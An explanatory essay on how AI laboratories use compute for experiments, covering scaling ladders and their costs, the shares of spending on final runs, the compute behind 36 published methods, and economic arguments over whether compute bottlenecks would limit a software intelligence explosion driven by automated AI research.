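Training on scientific papers from arXiv, a large online archive, doesn't produce better models and can make small ones worse, according to *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide by Hugging Face, the company behind the small open model SmolLM3. Hugging Face's explanation is that papers are highly specialised and written in a narrow academic style. That is plausible, but before the experiment it would have been just as easy to argue that papers are ideal training text for a model that should be good at science.

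The effects of changing a model are hard to predict from theory because training adjusts millions or billions of parameters at once, and the parts of a model affect each other. When Gundlach and colleagues undid four changes to the Transformer together, performance fell far less than the separate gains from each change had implied. Nobody can yet predict such interactions well enough to do without experiments.

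Theory is much more useful for changes that leave the result of a calculation the same, such as methods that only divide a model's arithmetic among many chips more efficiently. Mathematics guarantees that the model will learn the same thing, so engineers just have to check that the code is correct and fast. Theory also helps researchers work out some of the settings for a large model from those that worked for a small one.

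### From a small test to a large training run

A researcher testing a new optimizer needs a baseline to compare it with, usually a design that other teams have already used successfully. Hugging Face's standard test trained a model of about one billion parameters on 45 billion tokens, which took about a day and a half on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. The team changed one thing at a time, and a change that helped could become part of the baseline for the next test. Engineers call this "derisking", and the rule is never to adopt a change without testing that it helps.

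If the new optimizer has several parts, the researcher also runs ablations, which remove one part at a time. Otherwise she may credit the whole optimizer with a gain that comes from only one part.

A researcher testing a new optimizer must also tune the old one just as carefully. Tuning means searching for good hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) examined claims that new optimizers train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard one. Many of the papers making these claims had used the same recipe for their AdamW baselines. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model, so a poorly tuned baseline could account for all of a claimed doubling in speed.

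A fair comparison of two optimizers requires tuning each one separately. Wen and colleagues found that an optimizer called Lion works best when weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, is about 0.6, while AdamW works best at about 0.1. Each setting tried requires another training run. Researchers can't save much computing power by stopping runs early, because the ranking of two optimizers can flip near the end of training, when the learning rate falls.

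Even a fair comparison is noisy, and many claimed improvements are no larger than the noise. The result depends on the seed, a number that determines a model's random starting parameters and the order of its training data. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports that for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, changing the seed alone can move test accuracy by 2 to 4 per cent.

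*ReScraper* (2026), which compares ways of cleaning web pages for training, shows how much it can help to repeat training runs. Five models were trained on each of two cleaned collections, using different random seeds. They averaged 0.154 on a set of tests for one collection and 0.142 for the other. The standard deviation was about 0.004 in both groups, and the worst model in the better group beat the best in the other. If the true difference had been half as large, comparing one model from each group would have given the wrong order about one time in eight.

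Researchers often skip repeat runs because of the computing power they require. *ReScraper* reports repeat runs only at its smallest size. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports single runs for most of its experiments and three seeds only for the configuration that mattered most to its conclusions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that its team checked seeds late and found that it had been reporting differences too small for its experiments to detect.

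The researcher next repeats the comparison on increasingly large models, where many gains shrink. In tests by Wen and colleagues, the best new optimizers were about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. One of them was Muon, which a reader of Byrnes's essay had credited with a gain of about 2×. The developer of Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, nevertheless chose a version of Muon, so the remaining gain may be worth having.

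The hardware available for testing can also affect which method performs best. Semenov and colleagues ranked two other optimizers above Muon. Wen and colleagues think this is largely because Semenov's group seems to have used one to eight H100s, on which small batches are practical. Wen's group had the equivalent of about 12 H100s, which suited larger batches, and larger batches favour Muon.

Gains that appear only at scale are harder to detect, because small models may fail a test whatever their design. Allen-Zhu gave models one person's birth year, told them that a second person was born in the same year, and asked for the second person's birth year. All of his 1.3-billion-parameter models did no better than guessing, so he couldn't use the test to tell which design reasoned better. He therefore created artificial tasks that even tiny models can learn, and he reports that early results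 from larger models agree with the results on those tasks.

Hugging Face advises that a change which hurts a small model can be confidently ruled out for a large one. This rule saves a great deal of computing power, but it will discard good ideas if Sanderson and colleagues are right that some methods that hurt at low compute help at high compute. A laboratory that follows the rule will rarely find out which good ideas it discarded.

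The choice of tests affects how well a ladder of small models predicts the behaviour of large ones. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that rankings of small models are more likely to hold for large ones on tests where the differences between models' scores are large compared with the random variation in those scores. Averaging the scores of several copies of a model saved during training also improved the predictions. *DataDecide* (2025), a project on choosing training data with small experiments, points out that each model size needs suitable hyperparameters. Otherwise, the results partly reflect how well each model was tuned.

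If the gain survives all this, the laboratory uses the optimizer in a large run, which can still go wrong in ways that the small runs didn't reveal. Hugging Face's team restarted SmolLM3's training after one trillion of the planned 11 trillion tokens because of an unexpected problem at scale.

### What a ladder costs

Suppose the researcher chooses five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, each about three times the last. At each budget she trains five model sizes, because she doesn't know in advance which will perform best, and she trains each size with three seeds, for a total of 75 runs. The times below assume a single accelerator chip, such as an H100, sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about 40 per cent of an H100's peak speed.

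| Budget per run (FLOP) | Time per run | Time for 15 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10¹⁷ | 4 minutes | 1 hour |
| 3.2 × 10¹⁷ | 13 minutes | 3 hours |
| 1 × 10¹⁸ | 42 minutes | 10 hours |
| 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2.2 hours | 33 hours |
| 1 × 10¹⁹ | 6.9 hours | 104 hours |

The whole ladder takes about 2.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 150 hours on an H100. At $2 an hour, Epoch AI's general price for an H100, it costs about $300. The largest compute budget accounts for more than two thirds of that. Trying four learning rates at every point would quadruple the total.

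These experiments are very small. One of Hugging Face's standard tests used slightly more computing power than the entire ladder, and the team ran over 100 ablations while developing SmolLM3.

A single check at 10²² FLOP costs about 46 times as much as the ladder. It would occupy the accelerator for more than nine months, or cost about $14,000 if the researcher rented many accelerators at once. It also covers only one seed, one size and one group of settings. Testing both the new optimizer and the baseline with three seeds each would cost about $83,000, the cost of about 270 ladders.

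Leading companies' final training runs use even more compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4o, at least a thousand times as much as the single check. A company is unlikely to repeat such a run just to compare two optimizers, so some doubt always remains about how methods behave at full scale.

### How laboratories divide their computing power

In *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about 10 per cent of that went to the final training runs of models the company released or announced.

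The $5 billion comes from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were forecasts. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the latter spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed two years and so counted $2 billion for research. Assuming one year would raise the final runs' share to about 12 per cent, and assuming three would lower it to about 8 per cent.

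The cost of the final runs is less certain. The estimate for GPT-4.5 uses ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Combining the extremes gives a cost of $130 million to $1.2 billion, but even the upper figure is less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their spending before selling shares in Hong Kong. The result for MiniMax depends heavily on its video model, Hailuo 02, which accounts for about 40 per cent of the estimated cost of its final runs. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the final runs' share of R&D compute spending from 22.6 per cent to 12.2 per cent. The 12.2 per cent figure is a little too low because the total still includes research on Hailuo.

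These estimates measure spending rather than the number of operations performed. Denain and Wu note that experiments use chips less fully than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting. Final runs therefore probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) provides the best direct measurement of the computing power used in development. It reports the GPU-hours behind Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Development took 82.2 per cent of the 8.34 million GPU-hours. This figure includes hyperparameter searches, data experiments, ablations and failed runs, but excludes synthetic data generation. An earlier study of models that mostly needed only pretraining found a development share of about 50 per cent.

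Development took 68.5 per cent of the computing power in pretraining and more than 90 per cent in every later stage. The most extreme case was mid-training and data mixing, in which developers decide which collections of text to combine and train the model further on selected text. The final runs of this stage took about 62,000 GPU-hours, while the experiments took 2.4 million, over a third of the total for all development. If better data explains much of the recent progress on tests, part of the computing power behind that progress went into these experiments.

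For SmolLM3, ablations and debugging took 161,280 GPU-hours and the main run took 276,480. Hugging Face's figures cover only pretraining and mid-training, and the team started from a recipe that had already worked for a smaller model. Both facts probably help explain why the main run's share of the computing power was so much larger than for Olmo 3.

| Developer or model | Share going to final runs | Measured in |
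|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% | spending |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 12.3% | spending |
| Olmo 3 | 17.8% | GPU-hours |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | 22.6% | spending |
| SmolLM3, without the later stages | 63% | GPU-hours |

A company that follows others should need fewer experiments, since it can learn what works from them. Denain and Wu point out that MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and that three companies are too few to settle the question.

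Computing budgets have grown much larger since these measurements. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's computing commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times the 2025 figure. Outsiders don't know how much of that computing will go to experiments.

### The experiments behind 36 published methods

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett estimated how much computing power particular inventions had taken. He listed 36 methods that developers had used to pretrain two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and three of their predecessors. For each method, he found the paper that introduced it, estimated the compute used to train every model in that paper, and added up the estimates. He also recorded the speed of the hardware where he could.

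| Method | Year | Compute for the published experiments (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| SwiGLU activation function | 2020 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Rotary position encoding | 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Chinchilla scaling | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| Predicting several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ |

Nine of the 36 methods needed almost no training compute, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Another six, including the Transformer, took less compute than the $300 ladder described above. Twelve took more than 10²² FLOP.

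The amount of compute used to develop an invention was a poor guide to its value. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for most of the gain in pretraining up to 2023, yet the experiments for Chinchilla took about 2,600 times as much compute as those for the Transformer. However, the original Transformer experiments were too small to show how much the design's advantage would grow. Researchers learned that from later, larger runs, which Barnett's figure for the Transformer doesn't include.

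Excluding the nine methods that used the least compute, the compute behind new methods grew about 2.5-fold a year. The compute a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips alone can't explain the increase. The compute used in notable training runs grew faster, at about 4.1-fold a year.

Barnett then asked which methods researchers could still have developed under a legal cap on computing power. A cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a 2019 model, or a limit of eight H100s would each have ruled out about half of the methods, but not the same ones. For example, one technique for dividing a model among chips used almost no training compute, but its developers tested it on hardware as fast as about 350 H100s.

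He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival countries. His estimate of a cap's effect could be too high, because researchers could have used smaller models or run their hardware for longer. It could also be too low, because it covers only the experiments in the paper that introduced each method, leaving out failed ideas and most later tests at scale.

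Counting methods also gives each one equal weight. The GPT-2 cap would have allowed the Transformer but prevented the Chinchilla experiments. If the cap had also applied to ordinary training runs, losing the Chinchilla results would have mattered little, because the error they corrected wasted little compute in small models.

Past experiments may also be a poor guide to future ones. If the trends continued to 2028, the typical new method whose computing use can be measured would take about 10²⁴ FLOP. A cap on computing power that would once have been harmless could then prevent half of such methods.

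### How much of the spending is necessary

The published experiments for the 36 methods took about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, less than half of the roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used in DeepSeek-V3's final pretraining run. OpenAI spent $4.5 billion in 2024 outside its final runs. At $2 per H100-hour, and with the chips running at only a tenth of their peak speed, that would buy about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, over 500 times as much as the published experiments used.

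Most of this spending may be unnecessary for better algorithms, and some of it certainly has other purposes. OpenAI's research and development budget pays for synthetic data and for models that the company never releases, and it may include much work on fitting models to particular products. None of the estimates separates these uses from the search for better methods.

Some of the chip time that developers pay for is also idle. Morrison and colleagues found that in one part of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, even after considerable work to make the process efficient, the chips that update the model spent about 75 per cent of their time waiting for other chips to generate answers.

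Companies also have good reason to use computing power carelessly when it is cheap compared with researchers' time. If an hour of a researcher's time costs $200, a $300 ladder is worth running whenever it saves her two hours of thought, even if she could have predicted the result. Barnett expects that researchers with less computing power would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. Today's spending is therefore weak evidence of how much computing power researchers would need if chips were scarce.

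But a failed experiment is wasteful only if somebody could have known it would fail. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, choosing experiments better changed the computing required by a factor of about two, far less than the 500-fold gap between OpenAI's spending and the published experiments. Failed ideas, tests at scale and unpublished methods must account for at least some of the remaining gap.

Z.ai spent about 4 per cent as much as OpenAI on computing for research and development, so it had a stronger reason to economise. It still spent nearly 90 per cent of that money on things other than final training runs. Its budget may also include product work, but carelessness with cheap chips is a less convincing explanation for that high share at a company of that size.

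Small experiments are probably the easiest to cut, but cutting them saves the least computing power, since a whole ladder of them uses only about 2 per cent as much as one check at 10²² FLOP. A laboratory short of chips would have to give up some of its large checks, and would then adopt new methods with less idea of whether they work at scale.

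## Whether more researchers can make up for fewer experiments

A laboratory that can no longer do large test runs can still hire more or better researchers and hope that their thinking will replace some of the missing experiments. How well this works matters most for forecasts in which AI systems do the research, because a company could then increase its research labour a hundredfold without getting more chips for experiments.

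Some people expect a software intelligence explosion in that situation. AI researchers would improve the algorithms, better algorithms would give the company more and better AI researchers, and progress would keep accelerating without new hardware. The main objection is that the AI researchers would soon spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

### The bottleneck argument

The objection has three premises:

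- Better algorithms require both thought and experiments.
- Thought and experiments are complements, so plenty of one is of little use without more of the other.
- Compute for experiments grows much more slowly than the supply of thought.

If all three are true, adding researchers or making them cleverer will soon stop helping.

Almost everyone agrees that most progress needs experiments. Growth of 3.3-fold a year in AI chips, which supply the compute for experiments, would be extraordinary in most industries, but a company that automated its research might multiply its labour by far more than that within months. Most of the dispute is therefore about whether thought and experiments are complements, and how strongly.

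*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes the strongest form of the bottleneck, in which experimental compute is the only research input and extra researchers add nothing. The paper defends this assumption as plausible and as a way to keep the model simple, not as a measured fact.

### What each elasticity implies

Economists often combine two inputs with a constant-elasticity formula:

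*R* = (½·*E*^ρ + ½·*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

*R* is research effort, *E* is experimental compute, *L* is research labour and σ is the elasticity of substitution. *R*, *E* and *L* all start at 1, and the halves give compute and labour equal weight. When σ is exactly 1, ρ is 0 and the formula becomes *R* = √(*E·L*).

If labour rises 100-fold while experiments stay fixed, and σ is 0.7, then ρ is about −0.43 and *L*^ρ falls from 1 to 0.139. The average of 1 and 0.139 is 0.569, and raising that to the power 1/ρ, or −2.33, gives a research effort of 3.7. As labour keeps growing, *L*^ρ approaches zero and the average approaches one half, so research effort approaches a limit of about 5.

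| Elasticity σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 10,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 1.5 | 3.9 | 22 | 1,430 | none |

With σ at 0.7, 1 per cent more labour at first adds 0.5 per cent to research effort, but only 0.12 per cent after labour has grown 100-fold. If researchers duplicate each other's work, the pace of progress rises by less than effort does. With λ at one half, the 3.7-fold increase in effort speeds progress up 1.9-fold, and the 22-fold increase at σ = 1.5 speeds it up 4.7-fold.

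Oberfield and Raval estimated the figure of 0.7 in 2014 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), quotes a blog post in which Epoch AI applied it to AI research. Epoch AI concluded that, with complementarity this strong, an intelligence explosion would end before algorithms became ten times as efficient.

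Davidson is unsure how Epoch AI got that result, but diminishing returns can produce it. If λ and β are both 1, the growth rate is proportional to research effort divided by the level of efficiency already reached. A fivefold increase in effort then speeds up progress only until algorithms are five times as efficient, after which progress is slower than it was before the increase.

Whitfill and Wu worked out more generally when AI researchers would make progress accelerate on fixed hardware. They assumed that an AI system can fully replace a human researcher, and that more efficient algorithms let the same chips run proportionally more copies of it. In the terms of the law of idea production, their conditions are:

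| Elasticity σ | Condition for acceleration |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | β < 0 |
| Exactly 1 | (weight of labour) · λ/β > 1 |
| Above 1 | λ/β > 1 |

The ratio λ/β is the return to research. If β were negative, each improvement would make the next percentage gain easier, and a constant staff of human researchers could set off an explosion by themselves. Whitfill and Wu consider that possible but fairly implausible. An explosion is therefore unlikely if σ is below 1. If σ is above 1, it depends on whether the return to research is greater than 1, and estimates of that return are close to 1.

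### An estimate from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu then tried to estimate σ from what AI companies buy. If staff become more expensive relative to compute, a company that wants to keep its costs down will use more compute per employee, and σ measures how much more:

ln(research compute per employee) = σ · ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

If the price of staff relative to compute doubles, compute per employee rises about sixfold when σ is 2.58 and stays the same when σ is 0. The data covered OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each of one company in one year.

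The estimate for this raw-compute model was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which rises to 0.66 after allowing for doubts about the data. That estimate would make compute and labour strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu also tried a model in which companies need near-frontier experiments, which are close in size to their largest models. They measured the number of these experiments by dividing research compute by training compute, so a company whose models grow tenfold needs ten times the research compute to run the same number. They estimated an elasticity of −0.10 with this frontier-experiment model. The formula doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make thought and experiments perfect complements.

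The two models disagree because the price of an arithmetic operation fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Throughout, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If they wanted operations, their spending was shifting toward something that was getting cheaper, as one would expect if compute and researchers were substitutes. If they wanted near-frontier experiments, it was shifting toward something that was getting more expensive relative to researchers, as one would expect if the two were complements.

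The data can't show which model is right, and it has a serious gap. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the estimate of −0.10 in effect depends on whether companies had fewer employees when employees were relatively expensive, after allowing for the size of their models. Companies growing this fast may not have hired that way, whatever the true elasticity.

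The assumed ratio of one third doesn't affect the estimates if the true ratio stayed constant. But Whitfill and Wu warn that the frontier-experiment estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed a lot.

The substitutes result is also less secure than the estimate of 2.58 suggests. With data from 2020 onwards, the estimate fell to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. When Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated compute prices, it fell to 0.89, below the threshold of 1 for substitutes. They nevertheless describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar. The frontier-experiment estimate stayed between −0.77 and 0.13 in every check.

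Whitfill and Wu note one reason to doubt the raw-compute model. If it were right, allowing for training compute shouldn't have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still cites the findings for the possibility that experimental compute is a strong complement to labour, and leaves the full role of compute to future research.

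### Why a laboratory may differ from a factory

Davidson thinks manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research. A washing-machine factory has no obvious equivalent of testing an idea on a smaller model. An AI laboratory with far more labour could run such tests, design each experiment more carefully and stop unpromising runs early, and so learn more from the same chips.

Davidson also doubts that economists' estimates apply to changes this large. The ratio of labour to capital in their data typically varies about twofold, while automated research could change it by a factor of thousands. Many of the estimates cover only a year or so, which is too short for a business to reorganise around a new mix of inputs. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to 1, and he suggests that fast AI researchers could reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

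Economists' estimates are based on the number of workers, so they don't show the effect of workers becoming cleverer or thinking faster. Davidson mentions a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Under the formula with σ at 0.7 and equal weights, no amount of extra labour could produce a sixfold gain. Either the median guess is too high, or better researchers relieve the bottleneck in a way that more researchers can't.

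Davidson also argues that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Labour and experiments then grow together and neither runs short, so the elasticity hardly matters.

That argument works only if experiments can stay at the same level of capability. Better algorithms also make the company's best models more capable, and if researchers need to test ideas on models nearly as capable as those, each experiment takes the same fraction of the company's compute as before. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller and smaller runs.

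The evidence on whether small runs are enough to find improvements is mixed. Inventing the Transformer took very little compute, but the best new optimizers lost most of their advantage as models grew from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Epoch AI tested three scale-independent improvements on a small model and found a combined gain of about 3.5×, but it estimates that scale-dependent advances gave gains of 10× to 50× or more. If the largest gains mostly depend on scale, a laboratory limited to small runs could still find many improvements but would miss or undervalue the best ones.

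Davidson argues that a laboratory has several routes to better AI and needs only one that compute doesn't block. He ranks this as roughly his most important argument. If small runs are misleading, the laboratory might still design much better experiments, build better software around existing models, or use models to produce better training data. The argument that compute is a bottleneck works only if compute blocks all of these routes.

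Davidson settles on a σ between about 0.83 and 1 by working backwards from the maximum speed-up that adding researchers could produce. He finds it implausible that unlimited superhuman researchers on today's hardware would speed up progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that the speed-up would be less than thirtyfold. He concedes that a sceptic could accept a lower maximum.

AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were closer to the sceptic's view. They guessed that abundant AI labour with limited compute might make progress 2 to 20 times faster, though they stressed their uncertainty. If we treat their figures as ceilings, σ is between 0.5 and 0.81, entirely below Davidson's range.

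Davidson also says that the choice of σ within his range makes little difference at first. That is true for a tenfold increase in labour, which raises research effort 2.8-fold at σ = 0.83 and 3.2-fold at σ = 1. But the difference is already large after a thousandfold increase, which raises research effort 10-fold at σ = 0.83 and 32-fold at σ = 1. He concludes that there is a 10 to 40 per cent chance that a year of algorithmic progress, without more hardware, will at some point match the effect of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute.

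### A bottleneck without a ceiling

The need for compute can prevent an explosion even if σ is 1 and research effort has no ceiling. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill showed this in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They estimated that AI companies spend about two thirds of their research money on compute. If companies spend sensibly, that gives labour a weight of about a third, so the return to research that counts towards an explosion on fixed hardware is only a third of its usual value.

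One of their estimates uses OpenAI's growth from late 2022. In continuous rates, they put growth in compute at 1.3 a year and growth in staff at 0.85. Weighted by spending, research effort grew at about

0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

They estimate that algorithmic progress has a logarithmic growth rate of 1.1 per year, which is a tripling each year. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives a return to research of a little under 1, and a third of that is about 0.3. Their other estimates measured effort by the number of published papers and gave returns above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Dividing by three brought all the central estimates below 1.

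Eth and Davidson made a smaller correction for fixed hardware. They halved their range of 1 to 4, which left most of it above 1. Dividing by three would give 0.3 to 1.3, mostly below 1. Much of the disagreement between Forethought and Epoch AI therefore comes from two numbers, the return to research and the share of spending that goes to compute. That part of the disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed that σ was 1.

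Ho and Whitfill don't claim to have disproved an explosion. They say that counts of papers and staff are poor measures of research effort, since these counts leave out ideas borrowed from other fields and from universities. They also note that the formula allows unlimited researchers to produce unlimited progress at once, although some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

### Progress since AlexNet

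The years since AlexNet are a good test because compute and labour grew at very different rates. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If experimental compute also grew fourfold a year, it grew about 67-million-fold in the 13 years after AlexNet. Labour at the frontier grew far less. One reader of Davidson's essay guessed that it grew 1,000- to 10,000-fold.

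If raw compute and labour were complements with σ at 0.7, labour would have become extremely scarce relative to compute. Starting from equal weights in 2012, the formula implies that companies should now spend only 1 or 2 per cent of their research money on compute. Ho and Whitfill estimate that they spend about two thirds. For the formula to give two thirds today, compute's share in 2012 would have had to be about 99 per cent or more, and extra work by researchers would have been almost worthless. That is hard to believe of a program whose success LeCun credited partly to fast code and eight months of trials.

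This is strong evidence against applying the manufacturing figure to raw compute. It is much weaker evidence against a bottleneck in near-frontier experiments, because companies' models grew along with their compute. If the number of such experiments stayed constant while labour grew tenfold, after allowing for duplicated work and weaker recruits, then with σ at 0.7 the share of spending on compute would have risen from 50 to 73 per cent, close to what companies actually spend. The tenfold figure is only a guess, but the calculation shows that the history is compatible with labour and near-frontier experiments being complements.

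Davidson objects that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over those ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. If these experiments were the bottleneck, progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. But the relevant number may be how many experiments a single company can run, not the world total. In 2024, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research computing as on its final training runs, enough for roughly 900 experiments at 1% of what the final runs cost.

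*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that some of the steady progress attributed to software may have come from, or depended on, rising compute, since the two grew together. The Transformer is an example, because its advantage grows with compute. If larger training runs supplied part of the measured progress, they could have hidden a slowdown in the discovery of new methods.

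### DeepSeek under export controls

DeepSeek appears to have made up for scarce chips with ingenuity. American export controls prevented it from buying Nvidia's best chips, and it trained its V3 model in 2024 on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Epoch AI notes that the company then seemed to catch up with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months, using less training compute.

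DeepSeek's technical report on V3 describes several ways of saving compute. For each token, the model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters. It stores a compressed record of earlier text and does much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. The engineers also arranged training so that the chips could keep calculating while data travelled over slow connections.

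Better scheduling is the clearest example of thought replacing compute, because it doesn't change the result of the calculation and doesn't need a long series of training runs to check it. Using 8-bit arithmetic also saves compute, but it can change what a model learns, so checking it required large experiments. DeepSeek tested it by training models on about a trillion tokens before relying on it. The company's figure of about 2.8 million GPU-hours for training V3 excludes earlier research and ablations, and outsiders don't know how much compute those took.

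DeepSeek also had help that a company at the frontier wouldn't have. It could build on published methods, and o1 had already shown that its approach to reasoning was worth pursuing. It's also not clear that DeepSeek had unusually good researchers. Epoch AI thinks the laboratories with the most compute probably also have the best talent, and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek.

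Even with perfect records from DeepSeek, we could learn little about σ. Suppose DeepSeek had as much research labour as a leading American company but only a tenth of the experimental compute. Under the formula, its research effort would be 24 per cent of its rival's if σ is 0.7, 32 per cent if σ is 1 and 39 per cent if σ is 1.5. Nobody can measure research effort accurately enough to distinguish between these figures. DeepSeek shows that a company with limited compute can stay close behind the leaders, but that is possible at all three values of σ.

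### Trials and surveys that could measure the elasticity

The most direct test would be a randomized trial. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, then compare the teams' results. Random assignment would avoid the main weakness of the company data, which is that companies that bought more compute also differed in other ways. Ho and Whitfill propose a simpler version that varies only the compute budget. They also propose testing how often methods that work in small training runs work in large ones.

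The trial should vary the amount of labour widely, because it would then need fewer teams. A team with ten times the labour should achieve 2.4 times as much if σ is 0.7 and 3.2 times as much if σ is 1. If the results of otherwise equal teams typically differ by a factor of two, the trial would need about 100 teams in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing these two values of σ. With 100 times the labour, a team should achieve 3.7 times as much if σ is 0.7 and 10 times as much if σ is 1, and about eight teams in each group would be enough.

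No company will give eight teams 100 times the usual staff, but a company could run many copies of an AI system. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour as a cheaper substitute for human labour. The drawback is that AI systems may be much better at some parts of research than others. If extra AI labour soon stopped helping because the AI system chose bad experiments, the people running the trial might wrongly blame a lack of compute.

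Cunningham and colleagues' cheapest suggestion is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The answers would help show how much weight labour and compute each carry, but they would reveal little about the elasticity, σ. With equal weights, doubling the researchers raises research effort by 38 per cent if σ is 0.7 and by 44 per cent if σ is 1.5, and no manager can guess precisely enough to tell these apart. Asking about a hundredfold increase in researchers would distinguish better between values of σ, but managers would have no experience to base their answers on.

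Any trial would also have to deal with scale. A trial with small models could show that good researchers need few small experiments, but not whether they need few near-frontier ones, which the strongest version of the bottleneck argument is about. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that testing methods at the frontier takes enough compute for a frontier training run, and very few organisations have that much.

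Whitfill and Wu wrote in August 2025 that they planned to run randomized trials. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues still listed surveys and field experiments inside AI companies as future work. They said they were actively pursuing some of the items on their list, but not which ones. No results from such a trial appear to have been published by early October 2026.

Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* changed who directed the experiments while keeping the hardware the same. It showed that better choices can save compute, but it didn't test what 100 times as many researchers would achieve. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI systems' abilities, compared the cost of using human labour and AI agents to speed up NanoGPT's training. After spending more than $10,000 on agents, it estimated that humans became more cost-effective at a budget somewhere between $0 and $3,000. This comparison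 measures how well AI labour replaces human labour on one task, but not how well either replaces experiments.

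## Software tools, tests and AI research assistants

Researchers have long used software tools to do more with the same time and hardware, and the AI agents that METR set to work on NanoGPT are a recent example. Older tools work out the mathematics of training automatically or run it quickly on a GPU. Tests are tools too, because researchers use the scores to decide which ideas to keep. AI agents depend on good tests even more than people do, and so far they have done best on tasks where a program can check the result.

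### Tools that make an idea cheap to try

Training adjusts each parameter of a model according to how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. Reverse-mode automatic differentiation finds this for every parameter by starting from the loss and working backwards through the calculation. For a model with a billion parameters, this takes about twice as much compute as running the model once, whereas nudging the parameters one at a time would take a billion runs. Running the model takes two operations per parameter per token and working backwards takes four, which is why the rule of thumb for training compute is six operations per parameter per token.

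Researchers have known the method for decades, but for a long time they derived the formulas for each new design by hand and then wrote code for them. A mistake in the algebra often made the model learn badly without crashing the program, so it looked like a flaw in the design itself. Frameworks such as Theano, TensorFlow and PyTorch removed this work. PyTorch, which Facebook released in 2017, records the calculations as a program runs and then differentiates them, so a researcher can change a model by editing a few lines of ordinary code.

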